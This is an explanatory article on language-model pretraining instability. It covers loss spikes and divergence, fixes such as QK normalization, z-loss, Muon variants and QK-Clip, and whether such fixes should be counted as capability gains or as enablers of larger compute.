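# Do training stability fixes count as capability gains, or do they only remove obstacles to scaling?

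## Unstable training runs, stability fixes and ways to count a gain

Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over hundreds of thousands of small steps. Sometimes the process breaks down: the model's errors grow instead of shrinking, and the developers may lose much of what they spent on the run. A stability fix is a change whose main effect is to prevent these breakdowns. It can be a change to the model's architecture, to the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) or to the arithmetic. Such a fix may do nothing for a model that was already training well, but it allows developers to train larger models, take larger steps or use faster arithmetic, and larger models trained with more computation are generally better. It is unclear whether the fix should count as a gain in capability or only as the removal of an obstacle to using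 more computation. The choice affects estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve and forecasts of what automated AI research could achieve.

### What a training run does

Pretraining is the stage that gives a language model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computation. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures the error in these predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. A loss of 0.9 nats (natural-logarithm units) means that the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 41 percent. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and the optimizer moves the weight that way. The learning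 rate sets the size of the move.

The compute needed for a training run, C, is counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and depends mainly on the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens of text, D. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by this approximation.

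A developer cannot try several versions of such a run, so the K2 team made its key decisions beforehand using small experiments. This works only to the extent that small models behave like large ones, and their stability often differs. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from reports by several teams that their large models became unstable under settings that had caused no trouble in small ones.

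Numerical precision is the number of bits the hardware uses to store and multiply each number. Two common formats are FP32, with 32 bits, and BF16, with 16. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic but rounds numbers more coarsely. The largest K2-Horizon model did its main calculations in BF16 and kept a master copy of its weights in FP32.

### How a run breaks down

A model with only two weights can show why the learning rate matters. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is lowest along the floor of a curved valley, where w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², so its walls are steeper in some places than in others. Near the floor, each training step multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature. With a curvature of 10, a learning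 rate of 0.05 halves the distance at every step. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so each step overshoots the floor and lands higher on the opposite wall, and the loss jumps. This happens wherever the product of the learning rate and the curvature exceeds 2.

A training run can recover from overshooting. Wortsman and colleagues summarize research in which the oscillation moves the weights into a flatter region, where the same learning rate is stable again. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, it is still an open problem whether the jumps seen in large pretraining runs arise this way. Researchers have proposed other causes, including internal scores that grow too large and optimizer statistics that lag behind the current state of the model.

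A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss that often recovers, while in a divergence the loss rises, sometimes slowly, and does not come back down. The line between them is a convention. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, call a run diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. They show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on text with 15 percent random noise, that differ only in the random seed. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, which they count as stable, and one had no serious trouble. Because chance matters so much, they repeated each experiment with 20 seeds and reported the share of runs that diverged. One smooth run after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

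Larger models tend to be less stable in training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with noisy data, the share of runs that diverged rose with model size, and adding layers did far more harm than widening them. The K2-Horizon runs fit this pattern only loosely. The flagship, with 375 billion parameters, was the least stable. In the first phase of its pretraining, the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint 13.8 times per 100,000 steps. But the 7-billion-parameter model was less stable than the 32-billion one, with 3.9 such returns per 100,000 steps compared with at most 1.2.

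### What a failure costs

The usual remedy is a rollback, in which developers stop the run and resume from an earlier saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint). In one episode on the K2-Horizon flagship, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and the team discarded roughly 2,500 steps of training. It made 40 rollbacks in all, the deepest of 4,217 steps, or just under 1 percent of the run. Some rollbacks did not help at first. Near step 199,500 the loss jumped to about 18, and most of the replays that reached that point failed there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past it, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Brief spikes do not require a rollback, and *K2-V2* (2025), which covers the predecessor model, reports rollbacks only for wide spikes classed as malignant.

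A divergence late in a run wastes more compute. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens at several learning rates. Two of the runs had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate began to climb and kept climbing. They call this a time bomb because it happens after the developer has used much of the planned compute. In companion tests on smaller models, lower precision in the output layer made the divergence start sooner.

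Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* cites projections of more than $1 billion per model by 2027. Those figures cover the run that produced the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies spend most of their research compute on other work, including models they never release, so a failed run may not be counted in the cost of any named model.

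Instability can also hold back training when no run fails, because the cautious settings that prevent most breakdowns can make training less effective. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a much lower learning rate prevented the spikes in its chemistry models, but training went more slowly and ended at a higher loss.

A stability fix, in the sense used here, changes the conditions that produce a breakdown. QK normalization, for example, keeps certain scores inside the model from growing without limit, and z-loss adds a small penalty when the model's output scores drift too far from zero. Rollbacks and skipped data are not stability fixes in this sense, because they deal with a breakdown after it happens. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the offending batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike.

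### Converting improvements into compute

A 0.05 drop in loss may take little compute for a small model and a great deal for a large one, so researchers prefer to express improvements as compute savings. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with half the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Ho and colleagues use this measure when they call one algorithm two times better than another.

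*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to improvements made after pretraining. It takes the performance that the improved model reaches with compute C, estimates the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match it, and reports C′/C, which is 5 in its toy example. This calculation gives the same number as the earlier one as long as the gain is the same at every scale. A method whose gain changes with the amount of training compute is scale-dependent, and a single figure for it holds only near the compute budget at which it was measured.

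An explainer in Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method has a gain of 2, a run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²² FLOP, so it should do as well as a run that uses the old method and twice the compute. This assumes that the old method would have worked at that scale.

### One imagined case and three senses of gain

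Suppose a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text. Adding a stability fix, with nothing else changed, leaves the final loss the same. A model ten times larger diverges on the same text without the fix but trains to the end with it.

Plausible losses for the two models come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that gives the loss from the size of the model, N, and the amount of text, D. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses constants from earlier work, which make the loss 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. By this formula, the small model reaches a loss of 2.33 and the large one, with ten times the compute, reaches 2.13. The developer clearly has a better model than before, but it is disputed how much of the improvement to credit to the fix, and three comparisons give three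 different answers.

**Gain at fixed settings** is the improvement from adding the fix and changing nothing else. In this example, the small model reaches 2.33 with or without the fix, so there is no improvement and the compute-equivalent gain is 1.

**Gain after retuning** is an improvement that appears once the developer adopts settings that the fix makes usable. The small model might now train stably at a higher learning rate, where the old method diverged, and end at a lower loss. If the old method would have needed 1.2 times the compute to reach that loss, the gain is 1.2. The comparison is fair only if the old method runs at its own best settings, because a poorly chosen learning rate for the old method would inflate the gain.

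**Gain in reach** is access to a model size or training budget that the old method could not use, or could use only inefficiently. A developer limited to one billion parameters could spend a larger budget only on more text. If the formula still holds for that much text, the small model would need about 12 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.13, which takes six times the compute of the larger model's run, and no amount of text would bring its loss below 2.04. For losses below 2.04, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for any method whose performance levels off. In practice the limit is seldom absolute, because a developer can often train the large model with a low learning rate and frequent rollbacks, and end with a loss somewhat above 2.13.

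The opposing view is that the fix only removes an obstacle and the added compute produces the gain. The scaling law has no term for stability. It gives a loss of 2.13 for a ten-billion-parameter model on that text, provided that the run finishes, and the whole drop from 2.33 comes from the larger N. By this reasoning the fix is like a reliable power supply, which the run needs but nobody would call a better algorithm. Someone who counts reach as a gain will answer that the same tenfold compute would have produced a failed run with the old method. Both descriptions are accurate, but they hold different things constant. Few authors openly defend their choice of what to hold constant, and more often it is implicit in how they measure progress.

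Ho and colleagues, for instance, estimated how much of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from better algorithms and how much from more compute, and found that compute contributed more. If the imagined fix counts as an algorithm, some of the credit for the ten-billion-parameter model moves from compute to algorithms.

How a stability fix is counted also matters for forecasts. The Epoch AI explainer discusses a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each software improvement speeds up the next. Its likelihood depends on the returns to research, or how much software efficiency rises as research effort accumulates, and on whether software can keep improving quickly without more training compute. A stability fix that still gives a gain after retuning would help immediately on existing hardware. If a fix only makes larger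 runs possible, automated researchers could discover it but would get nothing from it until someone supplied a larger training budget.

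## Fixes that permit higher learning rates

A higher learning rate often brings a model to a lower loss in the same number of steps, up to the point where training breaks down. QK normalization and z-loss both raise that point. Whether the trained model is better as a result depends on where the best learning rate was before the fix.

### Attention logits and QK normalization

Attention lets each token in a language model draw information from earlier ones. The model computes a query vector q for the token that receives the information and a key vector k for each token that could supply it. The attention logit for a pair is z = (q·k)/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights that are proportional to e^z and add up to 1.

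Attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits grow tenfold, the first weight exceeds 0.9999 and attention collapses onto a single token. The collapse is hard to undo because the sensitivity of a weight p to its own logit is p(1 − p). For the first token, this falls from 0.22 to about 0.00005, leaving almost no gradient to spread the attention out again.

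The logits can grow quickly because the model's weights enter them twice, once through the query and once through the key. If the weights behind both vectors triple, the logits grow ninefold. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this is why attention logits are the first quantity to become too large. They found that the query and key vectors grew longer, but their directions did not become more alike. The instability also persisted when they replaced softmax with a function that does not force the attention weights to add up to 1, so the collapse cannot be the whole explanation.

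Dehghani and colleagues had encountered the problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. They addressed it with QK normalization, which rescales each query and key before the multiplication so that its entries have a typical size of 1. Each vector then has length √d, so no logit can exceed √d, or about 11 when d is 128. The model can still raise this limit through learned scale factors, but growth in the weights that produce q and k no longer affects the logits.

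The rescaling also changes the curvature of the loss. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida, 2026) points out that multiplying the normalized weights by a constant c leaves the loss unchanged and divides the curvature along them by c². By the overshooting rule from the two-weight model, plain gradient descent can then use four times the learning rate along these weights once they have doubled. With normalization, growth in these weights therefore makes them more stable instead of leading toward a breakdown.

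### Output logits and z-loss

The model's last layer computes a logit y for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is e^(yᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^y over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes Z but not the probabilities, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from drifting up or down together. In one 2.4-million-parameter model that Wortsman and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative and training diverged. This kind of divergence happens toward the end of a run.

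The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it harmful. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) illustrates this with eleven tokens. One has a logit of 128.5 and the other ten have 128, which gives the first a probability of 0.142. BF16 numbers in this range are 1 apart, so 128.5 rounds to 128 and the probability drops to 0.091. If the logits were near zero, BF16 could represent the same 0.5 difference exactly.

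According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Google's PaLM model identified this failure and introduced z-loss to prevent it. Z-loss adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss. This penalty is negligible when log Z is near 1 or −1 but reaches 1 nat at −100, so training pulls the logits back. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the divergence occurred at every model size without weight decay (a small shrinkage of all weights at each step), and z-loss prevented it. In their larger models, weight decay alone was also enough.

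### The experiment of Wortsman and colleagues

Researchers had found both failures in very large models, which few could afford to train repeatedly. Wortsman and colleagues showed that a high learning rate also produces them in small models. They trained models similar to GPT-2, from a few million to 4.8 billion parameters, with the AdamW optimizer. A standard run took 100,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate rose to a peak over the first 5,000 steps, then declined along a cosine curve. They repeated the run at seven peak rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

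To summarize each set of seven runs, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

E[min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*].

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, ℓ* is the best loss at any of the rates, and E is the average over all seven rates. The cap at ℓ₀ keeps one diverged run from dominating the result. The sensitivity is zero if all seven rates end at the same loss, and 1.0 if five end at a loss of 3.0 and two end at 6.5.

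Without QK normalization, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as models grew. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest tested. Sensitivity to the learning rate was considerably lower at every model size but still rose with scale, and it rose faster when models gained layers than when their layers were widened. A longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate increases, helped the larger models most.

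The team then tested whether it could predict a failure. At each learning rate, it recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps and fitted a curve of this value against model size. Every run with a value above about 10,000 had diverged. At a rate of 0.01, the predicted value for the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters, was above that level. The team trained a model of that size at this rate without QK normalization. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

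This correlation could arise if divergence caused the large logits, so Wortsman and colleagues also set the size of the logits directly in a 10-million-parameter model. The loss began to deteriorate when the largest logit was around 1,000. At 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention, which predicts each token from the one before it. This supports the view that large logits cause divergence, though the exact threshold is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that runs with high learning rates could diverge once the largest logit passed about 4,000, and runs on noisy data once it passed about 1,800. Some runs begin to fail at these levels, whereas all runs above 10,000 had failed.

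A later replication was less favorable to z-loss. Stollenwerk and colleagues used the same seven learning rates and a similar setup, with models of 16 to 221 million parameters. At the largest size, z-loss cut the sensitivity from 0.412 to 0.109, but some runs with z-loss still diverged at high learning rates. The team sees similar behavior in the original results. Part of the reason may be that z-loss restrains logits only through their combined effect on Z, so a single logit can become extremely negative without changing Z much.

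Their own alternative, μ-centering, lowered the sensitivity to 0.061. After each training step, it subtracts the average output vector from every token's output vector, which brings the average output logit to zero. They prove that this leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged, so in exact arithmetic a model would learn the same things with or without it. μ-centering therefore closely fits the description of a fix that only removes an obstacle, but with the rounded arithmetic used in practice, it can determine whether a run at a high learning rate succeeds.

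Sometimes a model needs more than one fix. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) trained a 45-million-parameter transformer at a learning rate of 1, more than three times the top of Wortsman and colleagues' range. The model diverged with either QK normalization or a normalization just before the output logits, but trained stably with both. A developer who tested them only separately at that rate would have concluded that neither helped.

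### Whether the best loss improves

Learning-rate sensitivity does not show whether a fix improves the best model, because the formula subtracts the best loss from the loss at each learning rate. A fix that lowered the loss by 0.1 at every rate would leave sensitivity unchanged, and one that improved only the best run would raise it.

In an appendix, Wortsman and colleagues note that the curves of loss against learning rate are indistinguishable with and without QK normalization up to some critical rate. The same holds for z-loss. These fixes therefore bring no gain at fixed settings below the critical rate, but above it they allow training to continue where it would otherwise break down.

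A fix that permits higher learning rates can lower the best achievable loss if, without the fix, loss is still falling as the learning rate approaches the point where training breaks down. If loss is lowest at a smaller learning rate, the fix only makes a good rate easier to find. The rate at which training breaks down also changes with model size, so the same fix may considerably improve the best large model without improving the best small one.

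### When the best rate was already stable

Wortsman and colleagues recognized that a wider range of usable learning rates might have little practical value. They tested μParam, a method of scaling learning rates to keep the best rate the same as a model gets wider. It kept the best rate the same but reduced neither the loss nor the sensitivity to learning rate. They remarked that lower sensitivity is unimportant in practice if the best rate does not change, since a developer can find that rate on a small model and reuse it. Models using a fuller version of μParam with QK normalization trained without diverging even at a learning rate of 1. At the best rate, however, the fuller version was no better than the simple one in the largest models they compared.

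Musec, a recent change to the Muon optimizer, is another clear example. Several large language models have been trained with Muon, which keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and adjusts it so that every direction in the matrix receives an update of about the same size. This speeds up learning, but it also amplifies directions in which the gradients were weak, and the weights can grow out of control. *MUSEC* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) caps the strongest directions and leaves the weaker ones as they are.

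Researchers tested Musec against Muon and MuonClip on models of 491 million to 1.63 billion parameters, at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.8, and tuned the weight decay separately at each rate. MuonClip is a variant of Muon from the developers of Kimi K2 that limits only the query and key weights. At the lowest rates, all the methods reached a similar loss. At the highest, Muon failed at every model size, and MuonClip failed at every size except the largest, where it finished with a much worse loss. Musec remained stable throughout. At a rate of 0.2, the spectral norm of the weight matrices (the most they can stretch a vector) reached 300 to 400 under Muon and stayed below 10 under Musec.

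When each method ran at its best settings, however, Liu and colleagues found that Musec only matched the Muon variants, which suggests that its compute-equivalent gain after retuning is about 1. All the Muon-type optimizers reached a lower loss than AdamW at their best learning rates, so the improvement came from Muon, and Musec made it easier to obtain. Training steps took about as long as before.

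Easier tuning still saves compute, because a developer who can trust a wide range of learning rates needs fewer trial runs and wastes less when a guess is wrong. Final runs take only a minority of research compute, as noted earlier, so the saving may be worthwhile. But a measure that compares only the best run of each method won't include it.

QK normalization has also been neutral in some recent tests. *SimpleGPT* (2026) compared it with the original GPT-2 design at 1.4 billion parameters and about 50 billion tokens, and found almost identical validation losses. Ishikawa and colleagues found that it widened the range of good learning rates in their standard GPT experiments, but raised the loss in a variant that divides q·k by d instead of √d. The two changes together may restrict attention too much. Unless the model learns larger scale factors, normalizing the vectors and dividing by d prevents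 any logit from exceeding 1, so attention cannot concentrate strongly on any token even where it should.

### When the best rate was out of reach

The clearest example of a gain after retuning comes from a small experiment in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025). Its subject was a language model with 360 million parameters that had already gone through pretraining. The researchers removed the component that encodes the order of the tokens and trained the model further to adapt to the change. They did this at three learning rates, with and without QK normalization, and obtained these final losses:

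| Learning rate | Without QK normalization | With QK normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 2.713 | 3.102 |
| 0.0003 | 2.530 | 2.555 |
| 0.001 | 6.334 | 2.496 |

At the two lower learning rates, adding the fix made the model worse, so the gain at fixed settings was negative. At 0.001, the model without the fix had loss spikes and ended much worse than the model with it. The gain after retuning is instead the difference between the best runs in each column, 2.530 without the fix and 2.496 with it, an improvement of 0.034.

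Even this figure is probably a little too high, because the three learning rates are far apart and the model without QK normalization might have done better at a rate between 0.0003 and 0.001. The experiment also adapted an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Still, it shows that the conclusion depends heavily on which runs are compared. From the same six runs, one could report that QK normalization worsens the result by 0.025, improves it by 0.034 or improves it by 3.8.

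The Llama 2 experiments in *SimpleGPT* carry a similar risk. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a one-billion-parameter model with QK normalization was only slightly better than one without it. The difference was larger at 0.002, but the model without it was already having trouble converging at that rate, which accounts for part of the difference. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports a more favorable result for models with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, where QK normalization lowered the final validation loss by 2.6 percent.

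*SimpleGPT* also tested a more thorough fix, which adds normalization after nearly every matrix multiplication and allows learning rates three to ten times higher. In the one-billion-parameter comparison, the new design had a training loss of 2.446 after 26 billion tokens, compared with 2.478 for the best-performing version with QK normalization. By the scaling law quoted earlier, a model of this size would need roughly a quarter more text, and so a quarter more compute, to lower its loss by 0.032. This conversion is rough because the law's constants come from other models and data. The new design also makes each training step about 3 percent slower.

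Stability may not account for all of this gain. The new design was better at every learning rate tested, including those at which the baseline trained well. *SimpleGPT* proposes that the extra normalization also lets the model represent more complicated functions. With seven billion parameters, the advantage grew to 0.08, but the new design ran at three times the learning rate used for the original Llama 2 model, and *SimpleGPT* describes the baseline as best-performing only in the smaller comparison. Some of the larger advantage could therefore come from better tuning.

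Batch normalization, an older technique from image recognition, raises the same question of credit. It rescales each internal signal using that signal's average and spread over the current batch of examples. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, in a paper whose title describes it as a way to accelerate training. In recent tests by Ishikawa and colleagues on small image classifiers, removing it made the loss more sensitive to the learning rate, and combining it with weight decay gave high accuracy over a wider range of rates than either did alone. To the extent that batch normalization speeds up training by making higher rates usable, it is a stability fix whose benefit appears after retuning, and its inventors counted that benefit as an advance in method.

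### When the stable range narrows with size

A fix that is neutral in small models can become valuable in large ones if the highest stable learning rate falls as models grow. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) examined this by widening models trained with AdamW. Without QK normalization, the highest stable rate fell at least in inverse proportion to the width, and the best rate mostly fell with it. With QK normalization, the best rate fell more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. If these trends held over a sixteenfold increase in width, the best rate would drop by a factor of 16 without the fix and by a factor of 4 with it.

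The Musec experiments may show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues saw Muon become unstable only at a learning rate of 0.5 in their smallest model, but at 0.1 and above in the two larger ones. The models also differed in how long they trained, so size may not be the only cause. If the threshold kept falling to Muon's best learning rate, Musec would begin to improve the best loss as well as the tuning. The largest model tested had 1.63 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

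But a lower learning rate does not always make the final model worse. *Transforming Rank* (2026) trained image classifiers of increasing depth that applied normalization after each block of layers. With small initial weights, the highest stable rate fell from 0.01 to 0.00003 as depth increased, but a low enough rate still gave a best accuracy of at least 50 percent at every depth. With initial weights twice as large, the best accuracy fell to 18 percent at a depth of 192 and to the level of chance at 384. No learning rate in the tested range prevented this, so a fix would have been a gain in reach for those networks. The chemistry models mentioned earlier fell between these outcomes, since a low rate worked but led to a higher loss.

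The most direct evidence of a benefit that depends on scale concerns ε, a constant in the AdamW optimizer that most developers leave at its default of 10⁻⁸. AdamW moves each weight by the learning rate times v/(√u + ε), where v is a running average of the weight's gradient and √u is a running measure of the gradient's size. The constant prevents division by zero, and it makes almost no difference while gradients are much larger than ε. Once gradients shrink to about 10⁻⁸, it halves the update, and at 10⁻⁹ it cuts the update by about 90 percent.

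Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and that the gradients in their largest runs were approaching ε. Gradients shrink because the output of the model's last block grows, and the normalization that follows divides the gradient by the size of that output. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge.

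The change adds no overhead and would have almost no effect in a small model with larger gradients. At 4.8 billion parameters, it produced a gain with the learning rate and other settings unchanged. Wortsman and colleagues expected the benefit to increase with further scale. But they tested it only at the highest learning rate in their range, where gradients are smallest, so the gain may be smaller at the model's best learning rate.

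## Fixes that permit larger models

Developers of very large models often say that a training run would have failed without a stability fix. This is a stronger claim than saying that the fix lowers loss at a high learning rate. The value of such a fix depends on what the developer would have done without it.

### Comparing a fix with the best workaround

Without the fix, a developer with a compute budget C could lower the learning rate, restart from a checkpoint and skip some data after each loss spike, or train a smaller model on more text. They could also abandon the large run and keep the best model they already have. Suppose these workarounds end at losses W₁, W₂ and so on, with failed attempts counted toward the budget, and the run with the fix ends at F. The gain in reach at that budget is

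min(W₁, W₂, …) − F.

The corresponding compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the smallest budget with which any workaround reaches F.

In the imagined case from the first section, the fix allowed a ten-billion-parameter model to train on 200 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.133, about 0.2 lower than the one-billion-parameter model's 2.33. But a developer who abandons the large run still has most of the budget left, and could bring the small model down to 2.19 by training it on ten times as much text. If restarts used up a sixth of the budget but let the large model finish training, it would train on 167 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.148 under the scaling law. Compared with restarts, the fix lowers the loss by only 0.015, and its compute-equivalent gain is 1.2, down from 6 when measured against the small model.

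The value of a fix can therefore shrink when somebody invents a better workaround or a rival fix. It also depends on risk, because the developer has to decide whether to use the fix before knowing how the run will go. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of diverging beyond repair at the halfway point, and the developer starts over each time, the developer wastes an average of a sixth of a full run's compute. A fix that removes this risk has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.17 on average, even though three out of four first attempts would succeed without it.

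### Restarts and lower learning rates in early large runs

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, had loss spikes during training even though its developers limited the size of the gradients. After a spike, they restarted from a checkpoint shortly before it and skipped the batches of text around that point, and the spike did not return. The text alone did not cause the spikes, since the same batches caused none when training started from a different checkpoint. PaLM already used z-loss, a stability fix, but it did not prevent every spike. A further fix that prevented the rest would have avoided the repeated steps and any lasting harm from the spikes.

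Meta's team relied more on the learning rate when it trained OPT-175B the same year. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. It also tightened the limit on gradients and briefly tried a different optimizer. The team's published logbook shows how much work this took, but it can't show how much lower the final loss would have been with a steady, higher learning rate.

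QK normalization in the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer of Dehghani and colleagues is the usual example of a fix that a large model needed. It had stopped training from diverging in a smaller model of the same kind, so the team used it in the full-size run and had no reason to test whether a low learning rate would also have worked. Later experiments by Wortsman and colleagues suggest that it might have, because their models without QK normalization diverged only above a certain learning rate. Training would then have been slower, or the resulting model worse.

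Even if all 40 rollbacks in training the K2-Horizon flagship had gone back as far as the deepest one, they would have wasted less than 40 percent of a run's compute. A perfect fix would therefore have had a compute-equivalent gain of at most 1.4 over rollbacks, assuming that the spikes did not harm the final model. This rough estimate leaves out staff time and the time hardware sat idle while the team worked out where to restart.

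### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

QK-Clip first appeared as part of MuonClip, an optimizer that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used in a much larger training run. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the resulting language model, a mixture of experts in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the active parameters count.

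The company chose Muon because, in its earlier experiments, Muon had reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same compute. As the company scaled Muon up, however, attention logits grew out of control more often than they did with AdamW. The Kimi team hypothesizes that this happens because Muon's updates push about equally hard in all directions, while AdamW's are concentrated in a few. On this account, part of a Muon update is more likely to line up with a direction the weight matrix already stretches strongly and stretch it further. This growth compounds in the attention logits, where query and key weights multiply. As support, the team notes that the weights of an earlier 16-billion-parameter model had their strength spread over more directions when trained with Muon than with AdamW.

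QK normalization, the obvious remedy, did not fit Kimi K2's attention design. The model uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed summary of each token instead of its full keys. When the finished model runs, it never constructs the full keys that QK normalization would have to rescale. Another known method caps the logits but still lets the underlying query-key products grow.

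QK-Clip shrinks the weights instead. Each layer of Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own weights. After every Muon update, the training program looks up each head's largest attention logit in the current batch, S. It changes the head's weights only if S exceeds a threshold τ, which the team set at 100. In that case, it calculates γ = τ/S and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ, which multiplies their product by γ. For a head with S = 400, γ is 0.25, so the program halves both sets of weights, and the same text would now give a largest logit of 100.

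All heads share the part of each key that carries information about the token's position. Shrinking it would disturb heads whose logits are normal, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ. The clip changes only the weights with which the next step begins, not the calculation in the current step.

The team first trained a 53-billion-parameter mixture of experts, with 9 billion active parameters, using Muon without the clip. The largest attention logit soon passed 1,000. The team says logits this large usually cause instability, including large loss spikes and occasional divergence. This was a warning sign but did not show that the run would fail, since some of the runs described earlier diverged only at much larger values.

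In the full run, the largest logits quickly rose to 100 and stayed there until about 30 percent of the way through training, then declined on their own. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the heads triggered the clip at least once, and none did in the remaining 160,000 or so steps. The unsmoothed loss curve, which omits only the very beginning of training, has no spikes.

To check that the clip did no harm, the team trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one with ordinary Muon and one with the clip at a much stricter threshold of 30. The loss curves were nearly the same, and tests of the finished models showed no significant loss of performance, so the gain at fixed settings was about zero at that size. The clip may sometimes improve performance. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 2 to 4 points higher on two tasks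 with Muon and QK-Clip than with Muon alone. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has already completed pretraining, so the result has little bearing on reach.

### Muon's advantage and whether it needed the clip

A run of this size did not require QK-Clip. DeepSeek-V3, whose design Kimi K2 largely follows, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used AdamW and reported no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. Moonshot could probably have trained Kimi K2 with AdamW too. QK-Clip made Muon safer at a scale that AdamW could already reach, so its value cannot exceed Muon's advantage over AdamW at that scale.

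Estimates of that advantage vary widely. In the earlier Moonshot work, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Jingyuan Liu and colleagues fitted scaling laws and found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) gives a similar range, 48 to 52 percent. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of only 10 to 15 percent in tokens, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2. Differences in how well each team tuned AdamW could account for some of the gap.

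Comparisons between optimizers also depend on whether they use equal data or equal running time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models after equal running time. That benchmark's version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer's own calculations. That share should be much smaller in a run like Kimi K2, where each update follows a batch of 67 million tokens.

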